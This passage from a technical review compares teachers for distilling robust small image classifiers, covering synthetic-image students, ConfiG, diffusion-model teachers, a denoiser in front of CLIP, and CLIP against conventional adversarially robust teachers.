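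Despite its good results on photographs, the student is less robust than its teacher. Under noise, blur and other common corruptions of medium strength, the teacher's accuracy on pets fell 11.5 points, from 89.7% to 78.2%, while that of the student trained on synthetic pictures fell 21.3 points, from 87.5% to 66.2%. Training with the CLIP loss gave 40.0% accuracy on the same corrupted pictures, below the 52.4% of the student trained only on web images.

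The benefit also depends on the task. Synthetic images can teach a small network which distinctions to make within a narrow field such as car models, but they added almost nothing to real web images for general object recognition. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 varied classes, the student scored 74.3% after training on web images, 74.0% when synthetic images were added, and 81.8% after training on real ImageNet images. On sketches of the same classes, adding synthetic images raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.3%, still 20 points below the teacher. Popp and colleagues suspect that the synthetic images did not capture the diversity of the real ones.

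### ConfiG: editing pictures until teacher and student disagree

Varied prompts make the training images more diverse, so some may show what the student hasn't learned. ConfiG, from the later paper by Popp and colleagues, searches for such images by minimising S(x′)² + (1 − T(x′))². The portrait task, whose training set contains only young blond women and old men who aren't blond, shows how this works.

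Suppose ConfiG starts from a photograph of an old, dark-haired man and the target class is "woman". The objective for three pictures would be as follows, using made-up but plausible confidences.

| Picture | Student: woman | Teacher: woman | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original man | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| A young blond woman | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| An old, dark-haired woman | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

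Turning the man into a young blond woman barely lowers the objective, because the student classifies her correctly. The objective is low only for a picture that the teacher recognizes as a woman and the student doesn't, and such pictures come from the group missing in training. Users don't have to specify that age and hair colour are the shortcut.

To edit a photograph, ConfiG first finds a noise pattern and text settings from which Stable Diffusion can rebuild it, and swaps the class in the prompt while keeping most of the picture. It then adjusts the noise and text settings along the gradient of the objective. The squares in the objective strengthen this gradient while the student is still very confident. ConfiG makes one edited picture for each photograph, and training uses the edited version about half the time.

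In an ablation, Popp and colleagues tried each step alone. The first two columns below give the student's accuracy in the worst group, and the last gives its overall accuracy on BAR's sports pictures.

| Training images | Portraits, worst group | Birds, worst group | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.44 | 12.97 | 37.69 |
| With optimized pictures, no class swap | 71.11 | 21.63 | 39.40 |
| With class swap, no optimization | 86.99 | 33.20 | 44.09 |
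| Full ConfiG | 88.15 | 39.50 | 58.66 |

On portraits, the class swap accounts for almost the whole gain, although neither the student nor the teacher influences those edits. All the men in the training set are old and dark-haired, so turning one into a woman without changing his age or hair color produces an example of the missing group. The search for disagreement matters most on BAR, where it adds 14.6 points over the class swap alone. There, ConfiG was about level with Diff-Mix, which made 28 pictures per photograph with roughly the same amount of compute. Doubling the number of pictures put ConfiG slightly ahead, at 63.12% against 61.44%.

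Combining ConfiG with stronger ordinary augmentations gave the best results on missing groups. With stronger crops and flips, the worst group among the portraits reached 90.98%, less than a point below the teacher. The best result among the birds was 53.10%, still about 41 points below the teacher. It came from adding CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another.

In these experiments, the teacher also contributed little when the training set lacked the right pictures. A student trained on real portraits with true labels and no teacher had 57.84% accuracy in its worst group, compared with 53.44% for the distilled student. That difference is within the variation between runs. The two students also performed about equally on BAR. Methods designed to remove bias from a fixed training set also failed to solve the problem. uLA, for example, reached 45.57% in the worst portrait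 group, but 89.12% when trained on ConfiG's pictures with labels from the teacher.

ConfiG raised a ViT-T student's accuracy from 71.46% to 80.02% on a hundred ImageNet classes with a hundred training photographs each. ActGen, which generates pictures that are hard for the student without using the teacher, reached 78.36%. The teacher was a model trained on all of ImageNet rather than CLIP, so it had probably learned from many photographs withheld from the student. Popp and colleagues also measured how well the models distinguish pictures of a class from pictures that show only something often found with it. The student's score rose from 54.05 to 62.36, while the teacher scored 85.45.

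### A diffusion model as the teacher

A diffusion model that can generate images of a class must also have internal features that represent that class. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to teach a classifier. One obstacle is that the features also represent whatever usually appears with the class, such as the angler holding the fish in most pictures of a tench.

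To remove such extras, Xu and colleagues turn a training picture into a partly noisy code x and look for the directions v₁, …, v_k in which a small change to the code has the largest effect on the model's features. As long as the model knows the class label, moving in these directions mostly alters the background. They therefore remove them:

x̃ = x − Σ_i (v_i · x) v_i

The model then completes x̃ into a picture that shows the class and little else. The distillation method, CaDistill, trains the student on the whole dataset with true labels. It also aligns the student's features with the diffusion model's features for these simplified pictures, which number only a tenth of the training set.

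The effect on accuracy under distribution shift was small. A ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 46.1% on ImageNet-C and from 6.3% to 6.7% on ImageNet-A. The clearest gain was on a test that puts objects on backgrounds from other classes, where accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.6%.

The gains under attack look larger. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD rose from 33.4% to 47.9%, and on ImageNet the ResNet-50's rose from 15.6% to 21.9%. But the attacks took only five steps, with budgets of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is too small for an ordinary image file to record, because such files store pixel values as whole numbers. Xu and colleagues chose the settings so that the models would not all score zero, and an undefended network keeping a third of its accuracy suggests a mild attack. The students are somewhat less fragile than usual, but these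 tests don't show that they are as robust as ARD or RSLAD students, which are tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

Most of the gain also did not come from removing the extras. When Xu and colleagues used the same training losses with ordinary pictures from the diffusion model, the ResNet-50 reached 20.8% accuracy under PGD, a gain of 5.2 points compared with CaDistill's 6.3.

### A diffusion denoiser in front of CLIP

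Text-to-image models can also provide substantial adversarial robustness without real training images. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) did this without shrinking the classifier, by putting part of the diffusion model DeepFloyd-IF in front of a full-size CLIP ViT-B/32. The system adds random noise to the input image, the diffusion model removes it in one step, and CLIP classifies the result. The system repeats this with 100 noise patterns and takes a majority vote.

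An attacker's small perturbation is largely lost in the much stronger random noise. This defence also comes with a guarantee. If the winning class comes up with probability p, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.977, R is about 1.0. In practice, the system has to estimate p from 10,000 noisy copies, so the guarantee is statistical.

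Length here means the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1, rather than the largest change to any one value. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by 1/255 gives a length of about 1.5, so a guarantee up to 1.0 doesn't cover every attack with a budget of 1/255. The results can't be compared directly with those of the CLIP students. The table gives average accuracies in per cent over eight datasets, with about 500 test pictures from each.

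| Model | Attack of length 0.5 | Attack of length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| TeCoA, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 36.8 | 16.1 |
| CLIP with denoiser | 53.7 | 45.0 |
| CLIP with denoiser, guaranteed | 44.5 | 31.4 |

Even the guaranteed accuracy is higher than TeCoA's accuracy under an actual attack. Clean accuracy drops only slightly, from 70.3% for the original CLIP to 69.6% with the weaker noise. The advantage over TeCoA is largest on images unlike ImageNet's. On EuroSAT's satellite images, the system keeps 29.0% accuracy under the weaker attack, compared with 0.6% for TeCoA.

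Choi and colleagues fine-tuned both the denoiser and CLIP on one synthetic image per class. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 29.6% to 34.2% for perturbations of length up to 0.5, so most of the robustness was present before fine-tuning.

The method needs 100 passes through a diffusion model and another 100 through the classifier for every prediction. It also works for smaller classifiers. It raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet under the weaker attack from 5.2% to 57.0%, above the 51.0% of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. One could therefore distil CLIP into a small student and protect the student in the same way, but the denoiser would need far more computation than the student.

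## Do foundation-model teachers beat conventional robust teachers?

Most experiments with CLIP and diffusion models kept the teacher fixed and compared ways of training the student. But anyone who wants a small robust model also has to choose a teacher, and a conventional robust classifier is usually smaller than CLIP and takes less compute to run. A few experiments compared the two kinds of teacher under distribution shift. CLIP is clearly the better teacher for drawings and other renditions, but not for much else. For adversarial attacks, the evidence is indirect, because no published experiment seems to have compared an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP with a conventional robust classifier as teachers for the same small student.

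### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test changes the teacher and nothing else. The student's architecture and starting weights stay the same, and so do the training images, the loss, the amount of computation, the perturbation budget ε and the test attack. The benefit of a teacher T is then

gain(T) = accuracy of the student taught by T − accuracy of the same student without a teacher

The student trained without a teacher also needs a strong training method, which for adversarial robustness means TRADES or something similar. Using the same settings for every teacher can still favour one of them. For example, a distillation temperature of 4 may suit a very confident teacher but flatten a less confident teacher's predictions too much, so each teacher should get the same amount of tuning rather than the same temperature.

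*On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) comes close to this design for conventional teachers. It used a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student and varied only the teacher's training. On CIFAR-10, the student reached 47.66% under AutoAttack with an adversarially trained teacher and 44.63% with an ordinary one, while adversarial training without a teacher gave 46.99%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 24.61%, 19.56% and 19.67%, in the same order. The robust teacher therefore raised the student's accuracy under attack by three to five points over the ordinary teacher, but the ordinary teacher's student was four to five points more accurate on clean images.

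CLIP fits this design less neatly because it differs from a conventional classifier in size, architecture, training data and training task. Researchers can still compare the two to choose a teacher, but if CLIP does better, it is hard to attribute the improvement to broad pretraining in particular.

### Swapping teachers on ImageNet

*Distilling Out-of-Distribution Robustness from Vision-Language Foundation Models* provides the most useful comparison of teachers for distribution shift. Two of its teachers were CLIP models, ViT-L/14 and the smaller RN101, a convolutional network. The other three were trained only on ImageNet: a ViT-B/16 with discrete adversarial training (DAT), a ResNet-50 with AugMix, and DrViT-S, a small transformer that also takes codebook entries as input.

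Zhou and colleagues tested these teachers with ordinary distillation and with their own method, DAD. Ordinary distillation is the cleaner test of the teachers. DAD makes its altered images by attacking the teacher, so changing the teacher also changes the training images. The table shows the ordinary distillation results as accuracy in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, which is reported as an error rate (lower is better).

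| Student | Teacher | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 24.1 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 with DAT | 80.0 | 68.5 | 8.1 | 40.9 | 29.4 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | DrViT-S | 79.3 | 68.4 | 8.2 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 77.8 | 67.6 | 7.4 | 47.0 | 32.3 | 69.0 |
| ResNet-34 | none | 66.5 | 54.7 | 3.0 | 32.4 | 21.0 | 94.5 |
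| ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.6 | 61.5 | 1.9 | 37.9 | 25.6 | 80.2 |
| ResNet-34 | ViT-B/16 with DAT | 74.3 | 62.3 | 2.5 | 37.8 | 25.4 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-34 | DrViT-S | 74.2 | 62.1 | 2.5 | 38.2 | 25.4 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP RN101 | 72.4 | 61.2 | 3.9 | 45.4 | 29.8 | 79.8 |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.5 | 63.2 | 3.6 | 41.2 | 28.5 | 77.1 |

For the ResNet-50 student, CLIP is the best of the three teachers on renditions and sketches, by 5.3 and 2.3 points, and the worst on everything else. For the ResNet-34 student, CLIP ViT-L/14 also matches or narrowly beats the ImageNet teachers on clean images and corruptions.

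Much of the improvement comes from having any good teacher. CLIP ViT-L/14 raised the ResNet-34's accuracy on renditions by 8.8 points, but DrViT-S, which was not trained on CLIP's web data, raised it by 5.8. The ResNet-34 without a teacher may also be a weak baseline, since every teacher added at least 5.9 points to its clean accuracy, which is a lot for ordinary distillation.

CLIP's advantage also shrinks greatly in distillation. On ImageNet-R, CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 87.7%, 40 points above the DAT teacher's 47.3%, but their ResNet-50 students are only 6.1 points apart. The CLIP student closes 21% of the gap between a ResNet-50 trained without a teacher and its own teacher, while the DAT student closes 43%. CLIP is still the better teacher here because it is so much more robust to begin with.

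With DAD, CLIP's lead on renditions grows and its drop in clean accuracy becomes clearer. The last column in the next table averages seven test sets, counting ImageNet-C as 100 minus the error. The seventh set is Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints ImageNet pictures in the style of other images.

| Student | Teacher | ImageNet | R | Sketch | C (error) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
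| ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 with DAT | 80.4 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 65.6 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DrViT-S | 78.5 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP RN101 | 76.4 | 47.7 | 32.2 | 70.2 | 37.9 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.7 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 67.4 | 40.2 |
| ResNet-34 | ViT-B/16 with DAT | 69.2 | 38.7 | 25.0 | 79.0 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP RN101 | 65.4 | 42.5 | 26.3 | 85.3 | 30.5 |
| ResNet-34 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 29.1 | 82.0 | 32.4 |

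CLIP ViT-L/14 has the best average for both students, but only because two of the seven test sets consist of renditions and sketches. Over the other five, the DAT teacher leads by 40.4% to 38.8% for the ResNet-50 and by 32.0% to 30.3% for the ResNet-34. The choice of teacher should therefore depend on the kind of images the student will be used on, such as hand-drawn signs or foggy traffic scenes.

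Zhou and colleagues ran the same swap with a small transformer, ViT-S, but one row looks like a copying error because six of the seven results with the DAT teacher are identical to those without a teacher.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) found that CLIP itself is also weaker than Noisy Student on artificial shifts. Noisy Student is a classifier that learns from its own predictions on a large set of unlabelled pictures under heavy augmentation. The meta-analysis suggests that this augmentation explains Noisy Student's strength on artificial shifts and might help CLIP too.

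### Architecture and pretraining data

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the teacher's robustness matters most, because CLIP ViT-L/14 taught better than CLIP RN101 even though RN101's architecture is closer to a ResNet's. That result holds with DAD, but with ordinary distillation RN101 was the better teacher for the ResNet-34 on renditions (45.4% against 41.2%) and sketches. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (2023) distilled a CLIP ViT-B/16 into several students and got the best results when the student was also a vision transformer. A convolutional student may therefore make a CLIP transformer look like a worse teacher than it is.

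*Are Large Kernels Better Teachers than Transformers for ConvNets?* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of architecture more directly. Its teachers had similar sizes and ImageNet accuracies (79.8% to 82.7%), and the students were trained with the same recipe. Three teachers were transformers, and two, ConvNeXt-T and SLaK-T, were convolutional networks. A convolutional network computes each output from a square patch of its input, and the kernel size is the size of that patch. Kernels are mostly 3 by 3 in the ResNet-50 students, 7 by 7 in ConvNeXt-T and 51 by 51 in SLaK-T. The table gives the accuracies of the teachers and their students in per cent.

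| Teacher | Teacher, R | Teacher, A | Student, ImageNet | Student, R | Student, Sketch | Student, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 76.13 | 35.42 | 26.94 | 4.68 |
| ViT-S | 39.88 | 12.13 | 77.14 | 38.91 | 25.89 | 3.72 |
| Swin-T | 41.20 | 21.17 | 77.67 | 37.59 | 26.07 | 5.45 |
| CSWin-T | 44.99 | 31.58 | 77.68 | 38.43 | 27.00 | 6.27 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.13 | 24.02 | 78.04 | 39.02 | 27.74 | 5.91 |
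| SLaK-T | 45.33 | 29.89 | 78.57 | 40.16 | 28.54 | 7.12 |

SLaK-T produced the best student on every test, although ConvNeXt-T was itself more robust than SLaK-T to renditions and CSWin-T did better on ImageNet-A. Two of the transformer teachers made the student slightly worse on sketches. So among teachers of similar strength, architecture can matter more than a few points of robustness. The effect is small and depends on the loss. These students learned with NKD, a variant of distillation that treats the correct class and the other classes separately. With ordinary distillation, SLaK-T and ViT-S improved the ResNet-50 student's clean accuracy almost equally, by 0.92 and 0.83 points.

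To make the comparison fairer, Huang and colleagues also divide each student's gain by its teacher's accuracy. This changes little when all teachers score around 80%. If CLIP were compared with the DAT teacher on ImageNet-R, however, it would nearly halve the relative gain of CLIP's student, penalising CLIP for the robustness that makes it an attractive teacher.

A teacher can also help with renditions without CLIP's image–text training. Faghri, Pouransari and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforce Data, Multiply Impact*, compared 80 pretrained models and ensembles as teachers for three students. The best across all three was an ensemble of four classifiers pretrained on Instagram pictures. They stored its predictions on many augmented versions of each ImageNet picture and trained new models on them. A ResNet-50 gained 1.7 points on ImageNet, 3.5 on ImageNet-V2 and 10.0 on ImageNet-R. Ordinary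 distillation with CLIP ViT-L/14 gave gains of 1.7, 4.4 and 10.9 points. The training recipes differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it agrees with the finding by Fang and colleagues that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, with very little from its captions.

### Why stronger pretraining can make a worse teacher

Faghri and colleagues also found that the most accurate models were usually not the best teachers. Within a family of convolutional networks, students improved as teacher accuracy rose, but only up to a point, after which they stopped improving or got worse. In *ReMem*, Dong, Gui and colleagues (2025) saw the same with pretrained vision transformers. They fine-tuned three versions of ViT-B on CIFAR-100, one pretrained on ImageNet, one on the larger ImageNet-21K, and one on ImageNet-21K with strong augmentation. The last was the most accurate teacher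 but produced worse students.

Their explanation uses the mutual information between an image X and the teacher's output F:

I(X; F) = E[ log p(F | X) − log p(F) ]

It measures how well one could identify the teacher's input image from its output. If a teacher gives every cat picture a probability of 0.999 for cat, its soft labels are almost the same as the true labels, and the student learns almost nothing extra from them. A teacher that gives one cat picture a probability of 0.15 for dog and another 0.10 for fox gives the student information about each picture. Extensive pretraining lets a model fit the task so well that these differences disappear.

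Dong, Gui and colleagues traced much of the loss to the transformer's last few MLP blocks, which process each image patch separately. In strongly pretrained models, a given input may activate only about 1% of the neurons in such a block. If similar images activate the same few neurons, the block's outputs for them become nearly identical.

*ReMem* corrects this while fine-tuning the teacher, before distillation starts. It uses sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights W that still work after a small change Δ:

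minimise over W: max over ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(W + Δ)

Users of this technique normally want a more accurate model and set ρ to around 0.001. *ReMem* needs at least 0.05, which preserves more information but can cost the teacher some accuracy. On small datasets this does not work well, so the method also turns down the MLP blocks. If x is the input to a block, the output becomes

(2 − α) · x + α · MLP(x)

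with α below 1. Each layer multiplies what came before it by 2 − α, so the reduction is greatest at the top. With twelve layers and α = 0.8, the last MLP block counts only about a seventh as much as the first. After both changes, students kept improving as the teachers became larger and had more pretraining data.

Dong, Gui and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy, so we don't know whether the correction also transfers more robustness. The correction applies to teachers fine-tuned on the task's labels. Zero-shot CLIP has never trained on ImageNet's labels and may keep more information about each picture than those teachers do. But TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP on those labels, so a TeCoA teacher would be a natural candidate for the correction.

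### Fifteen robust teachers and one student

Lee and Chung (2025) ran the largest comparison of teachers for adversarial robustness, in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They distilled each of 15 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially robust models, into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods, including ARD and RSLAD. Attacks were limited to 8/255. None of the teachers was a CLIP model. The table shows six of the teachers, with the student's accuracy averaged over the six methods. "Transferable" measures how the teacher reacts to attacks on the student.

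| Teacher | Parameters (millions) | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Transferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 73.71 | 43.17 | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, version A | 267 | 70.69 | 46.40 | 37% |
| WideResNet-70-16, version B | 267 | 64.20 | 50.20 | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 63.38 | 42.05 | 15% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 13 | 58.50 | 46.72 | 42% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 56.94 | 51.87 | 98% |
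| none (TRADES) | | | 46.46 | |

The most robust teacher produced one of the least robust students, three points below TRADES, which uses no teacher. Students of five of the 15 teachers did worse than TRADES on average. Across all 15, the correlation between the teacher's robust accuracy and the student's is −0.33. The student's limited capacity can't fully explain this, since the two versions of the WideResNet-70-16 teacher are the same size but their students differ by nearly four points.

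The share of transferable examples predicts the outcome much better, with a correlation of 0.94. Let x_S be an image perturbed to fool the student and x_T the same image perturbed to fool the teacher. Lee and Chung call the example transferable if

KL(T(x_S), T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x_S), T(x_T))

A student's adversarial example is transferable if the teacher's prediction on it is at least as close to the teacher's prediction under a direct attack as to its prediction on the clean image. Suppose a teacher assigns a cat picture a probability of 0.95 for cat, which falls to 0.40 when the teacher itself is attacked. If the teacher assigns 0.50 to the student's adversarial example, the example is transferable. If it assigns 0.93, the example has hardly affected the teacher, and the student receives a target not much softer than the true label.

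Such confident targets seem to cause robust overfitting. The best evidence is an experiment in which Lee and Chung kept the same teacher, the WideResNet-70-16 in version B, and changed only its confidence by mixing the true label into its outputs. As they mixed in more of it, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more under attack and overfit more.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause because transferability depends on the trained student as well as the teacher. A student that overfits may develop weaknesses the teacher doesn't share. Transferability also can't be used to choose a teacher before training, since measuring it requires a trained student.

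Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training example by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on x_S, so confident targets count for less. With the WideResNet-94-16 as teacher, the ResNet-18 reached 50.34% under AutoAttack with SAAD, compared with 44.94% with IGDM, the best earlier method. With a teacher that already worked well, the gain was only 0.14 points. Choosing the right teacher helped more than SAAD did, since IGDM reached 53.45% with the far less robust WideResNet-34-10.

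The ranking of teachers also depends on the distillation method. The PreActResNet-18 teacher looks harmful with ARD, where its student scored 44.12%, but helpful with IGDM, where its student scored 50.46%. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023), which introduced IGDM, found on CIFAR-100 that another method, AdaAD, was clearly better than its rivals with strong teachers but hardly differed from them with weak ones. A comparison between CLIP and a conventional teacher would therefore need more than one distillation loss.

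It would also need more than one dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, Lee and Chung used a teacher that they class as ineffective, yet every distillation method beat TRADES by at least four points. RSLAD reached 21.42% and SAAD 23.42%, compared with 13.33% for TRADES. The failures on CIFAR-10 may not generalize to harder tasks, where a small network has more to gain from a teacher. Conventional set-ups remain the norm. The distillation method *CARD* (2026), for example, reports results with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student.

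### Images the student cannot learn robustly

In a second paper, Lee and Chung looked for the source of the problem in the training images. They trained 60 robust models of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds, and stopped each at its best robust accuracy. They call an image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 of its models fail on it. Of the 50,000 training images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and only 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Whether an image is learnable thus depends on the network, and small students have the most unlearnable images.

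Their theorem describes a simplified case with two classes. Each image contains random noise and either a feature that the student can represent or one that it can't. There are two teachers, and both classify the learnable images confidently. The "good" teacher is completely unsure about the other images, while the "bad" teacher is confident about them too, because it can use the feature that the student can't represent. The theorem states that, with high probability, both teachers' students learn the learnable feature. The good teacher's student becomes robust, with an error under attack close to zero on new learnable images. The bad teacher's student memorises noise in at least one unlearnable image, and its error under attack is at least about one half.

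The gradient shows why. If the student gives the correct class a probability s and the teacher gives it t, the loss pushes the student's logit in proportion to

t − s

On an unlearnable image, the student starts near s = 0.5. A good teacher has t = 0.5, so there is nothing to correct. With a bad teacher at t = 0.99, the student can't use the real feature, so it can only move towards the target by memorising the noise, and an attacker can later exploit what it memorised. The bad teacher's target is almost the same as the true label here, so its student should do about as well as one trained adversarially without a teacher. This roughly matches the CIFAR-10 results, where students of the WideResNet-28-10 scored between 40.57% and 44.76% with the earlier methods, compared with 40.85% for standard adversarial training.

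The proof assumes conditions far from those of real images. The number of values per image must exceed roughly the square of the number of training images, but CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images. The unlearnable images must also be very rare, but they make up about 10% of the training set for a ResNet-18. The theorem shows one way a robust teacher can do harm, but not how much of the harm in practice arises this way.

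A CIFAR-10 experiment by Lee and Chung gives more direct support. They built training sets from learnable images and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell for both standard adversarial training and distillation from a confident teacher, but stayed stable for distillation from an uncertain teacher.

This leads to a test that works before distillation. One trains a single model adversarially, collects the training images it gets wrong at its best point, and measures the teacher's average entropy on perturbed versions of them:

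H = average over these images of −Σ_c T(x′)_c · log T(x′)_c

Among public robust models, teachers with higher entropy tended to produce more robust students, while the teacher's own robust accuracy correlated negatively with the student's. One teacher had an entropy of 0.059, meaning it put nearly all its probability on one class, and its students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack across five distillation methods. Students of another teacher, whose entropy of 1.882 is about that of an even split among six or seven classes, averaged 50.59%.

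Stopping training earlier would have removed about half of that difference. Under PGD, the confident teacher's students finished 12.5 points behind the other students, but the gap was only 5.8 points when both groups were at their best epochs. After those epochs, the confident teacher's students lost 7.2 points and the others lost 0.5. High entropy alone also doesn't make a good teacher, because a teacher that is unsure about every image would teach nothing. It has to be unsure about the images that the student can't learn and confident about the rest.

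### What this predicts for a CLIP teacher

Fu and colleagues think an ordinary CLIP can teach robustness because adversarial examples made against another CLIP rarely fool it. By the reasoning in Lee and Chung's two papers, the same behaviour would make it a poor teacher. Many of these examples would probably not be transferable by their definition, because the teacher's predictions on them stay close to its predictions on clean images and far from its predictions on examples made to attack it directly.

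The results so far tend to support Lee and Chung's view. ALIGN, the teacher least affected by attacks on the student, was a worse teacher than CLIP, and even CLIP's student did poorly under AutoAttack. But ALIGN's low accuracy on the training images could explain its result equally well. Also, robust overfitting develops over many passes through a small dataset, so a short fine-tuning run on a pretrained CLIP may end before overfitting starts. Measuring transferability and entropy in that experiment would help decide between the two views.

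The theory doesn't settle whether an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP would make a good teacher. Such a model still fails on many perturbed images, so it may be suitably unsure about the hard ones. But a ViT-L/14 can probably use features that a MobileNetV2 cannot represent, which is what makes a teacher bad in the theorem. Students taught by the robust CLIP that Dong, Liu and colleagues used for MOO-AD did better than the same networks without a teacher, but those students were themselves pretrained CLIP models and so could represent more than a small network trained from scratch.

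CLIP's confidence also depends partly on its softmax scale and the list of class texts. CLIP multiplies its cosines by a constant of about 100 before the softmax. With two classes and cosines of 0.25 and 0.22, the better match gets a probability of 0.95. With a constant of 50, it would get 0.82. Lowering the constant therefore raises the entropy, but it does so for learnable images as well. Adding similar classes to the list also spreads the probability. Lee and Chung's entropy test would therefore have to use the same texts and constant as the distillation.

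### Why results from different papers can't settle it

Published students can't be fairly compared directly because the studies differ in almost every condition that a fair test would hold constant. The table gives typical settings for three of the studies.

| | Conventional teachers (Lee and Chung) | Robust CLIP teacher (MOO-AD) | Ordinary CLIP teacher (Fu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main student | ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | CLIP ViT-B/32, 88 million | CLIP ViT-B/32, 88 million |
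| Student's starting point | random weights | pretrained CLIP | pretrained CLIP |
| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
| Main budget ε | 8/255 | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Test | the same ten classes | ImageNet and 14 other datasets | Tiny-ImageNet and 15 other datasets |

The two kinds of teacher are hard to compare even on the same test set. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* reports 63.73% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack for a CLIP model trained with FARE, well above the 56.94% of the WideResNet-34-10 that taught the best ResNet-18. But the WideResNet was tested against attacks of up to 8/255, and the CLIP model presumably only 1/255, the budget in that paper's main comparison. CLIP models trained at 1/255 lose nearly all of their robustness at 4/255, so the WideResNet would almost certainly score higher if both were tested at 8/255. The WideResNet was also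 trained on CIFAR-10 and can recognise only its ten classes, while the CLIP model classified the images without training on them.

Image size makes even equal budgets hard to compare, because a CLIP input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. If every value changes by the full budget, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is

ε · √n

where n is the number of values. This gives 1.74 for 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and 3.04 for 2/255 on a CLIP input. By the largest change to any one value, the CIFAR-10 attack is four times as strong. By total length, it is weaker. When CLIP classifies an enlarged CIFAR-10 image, it also matters whether the attacker changes the small image or the enlarged one. In the enlarged image, each original pixel corresponds to 49 pixels that the attacker can change separately.

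The test set can reverse the ranking even among robust CLIP models. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) again found TeCoA better on ImageNet and FARE better elsewhere. The fine-tuning data also matters. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), fine-tuning with TeCoA on Tiny-ImageNet lowered CLIP's clean accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images from 42.55% to 16.36%. A conventional teacher could easily beat that CLIP model on satellite images but still lose to a CLIP model fine-tuned on broader data.

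ImageNet at 4/255 would suit a direct test, because TeCoA and FARE models already exist for that budget. One could distil a ResNet-18 from a TeCoA model, distil a second from a conventional classifier with similar accuracy under AutoAttack, and train a third with TRADES. Each teacher would need to be tried with several losses, with the temperature and stopping point tuned separately for each teacher. Attacking all three networks on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as well as on ImageNet would show whether CLIP's pretraining helps a small model when attacked images are also in an unfamiliar style.
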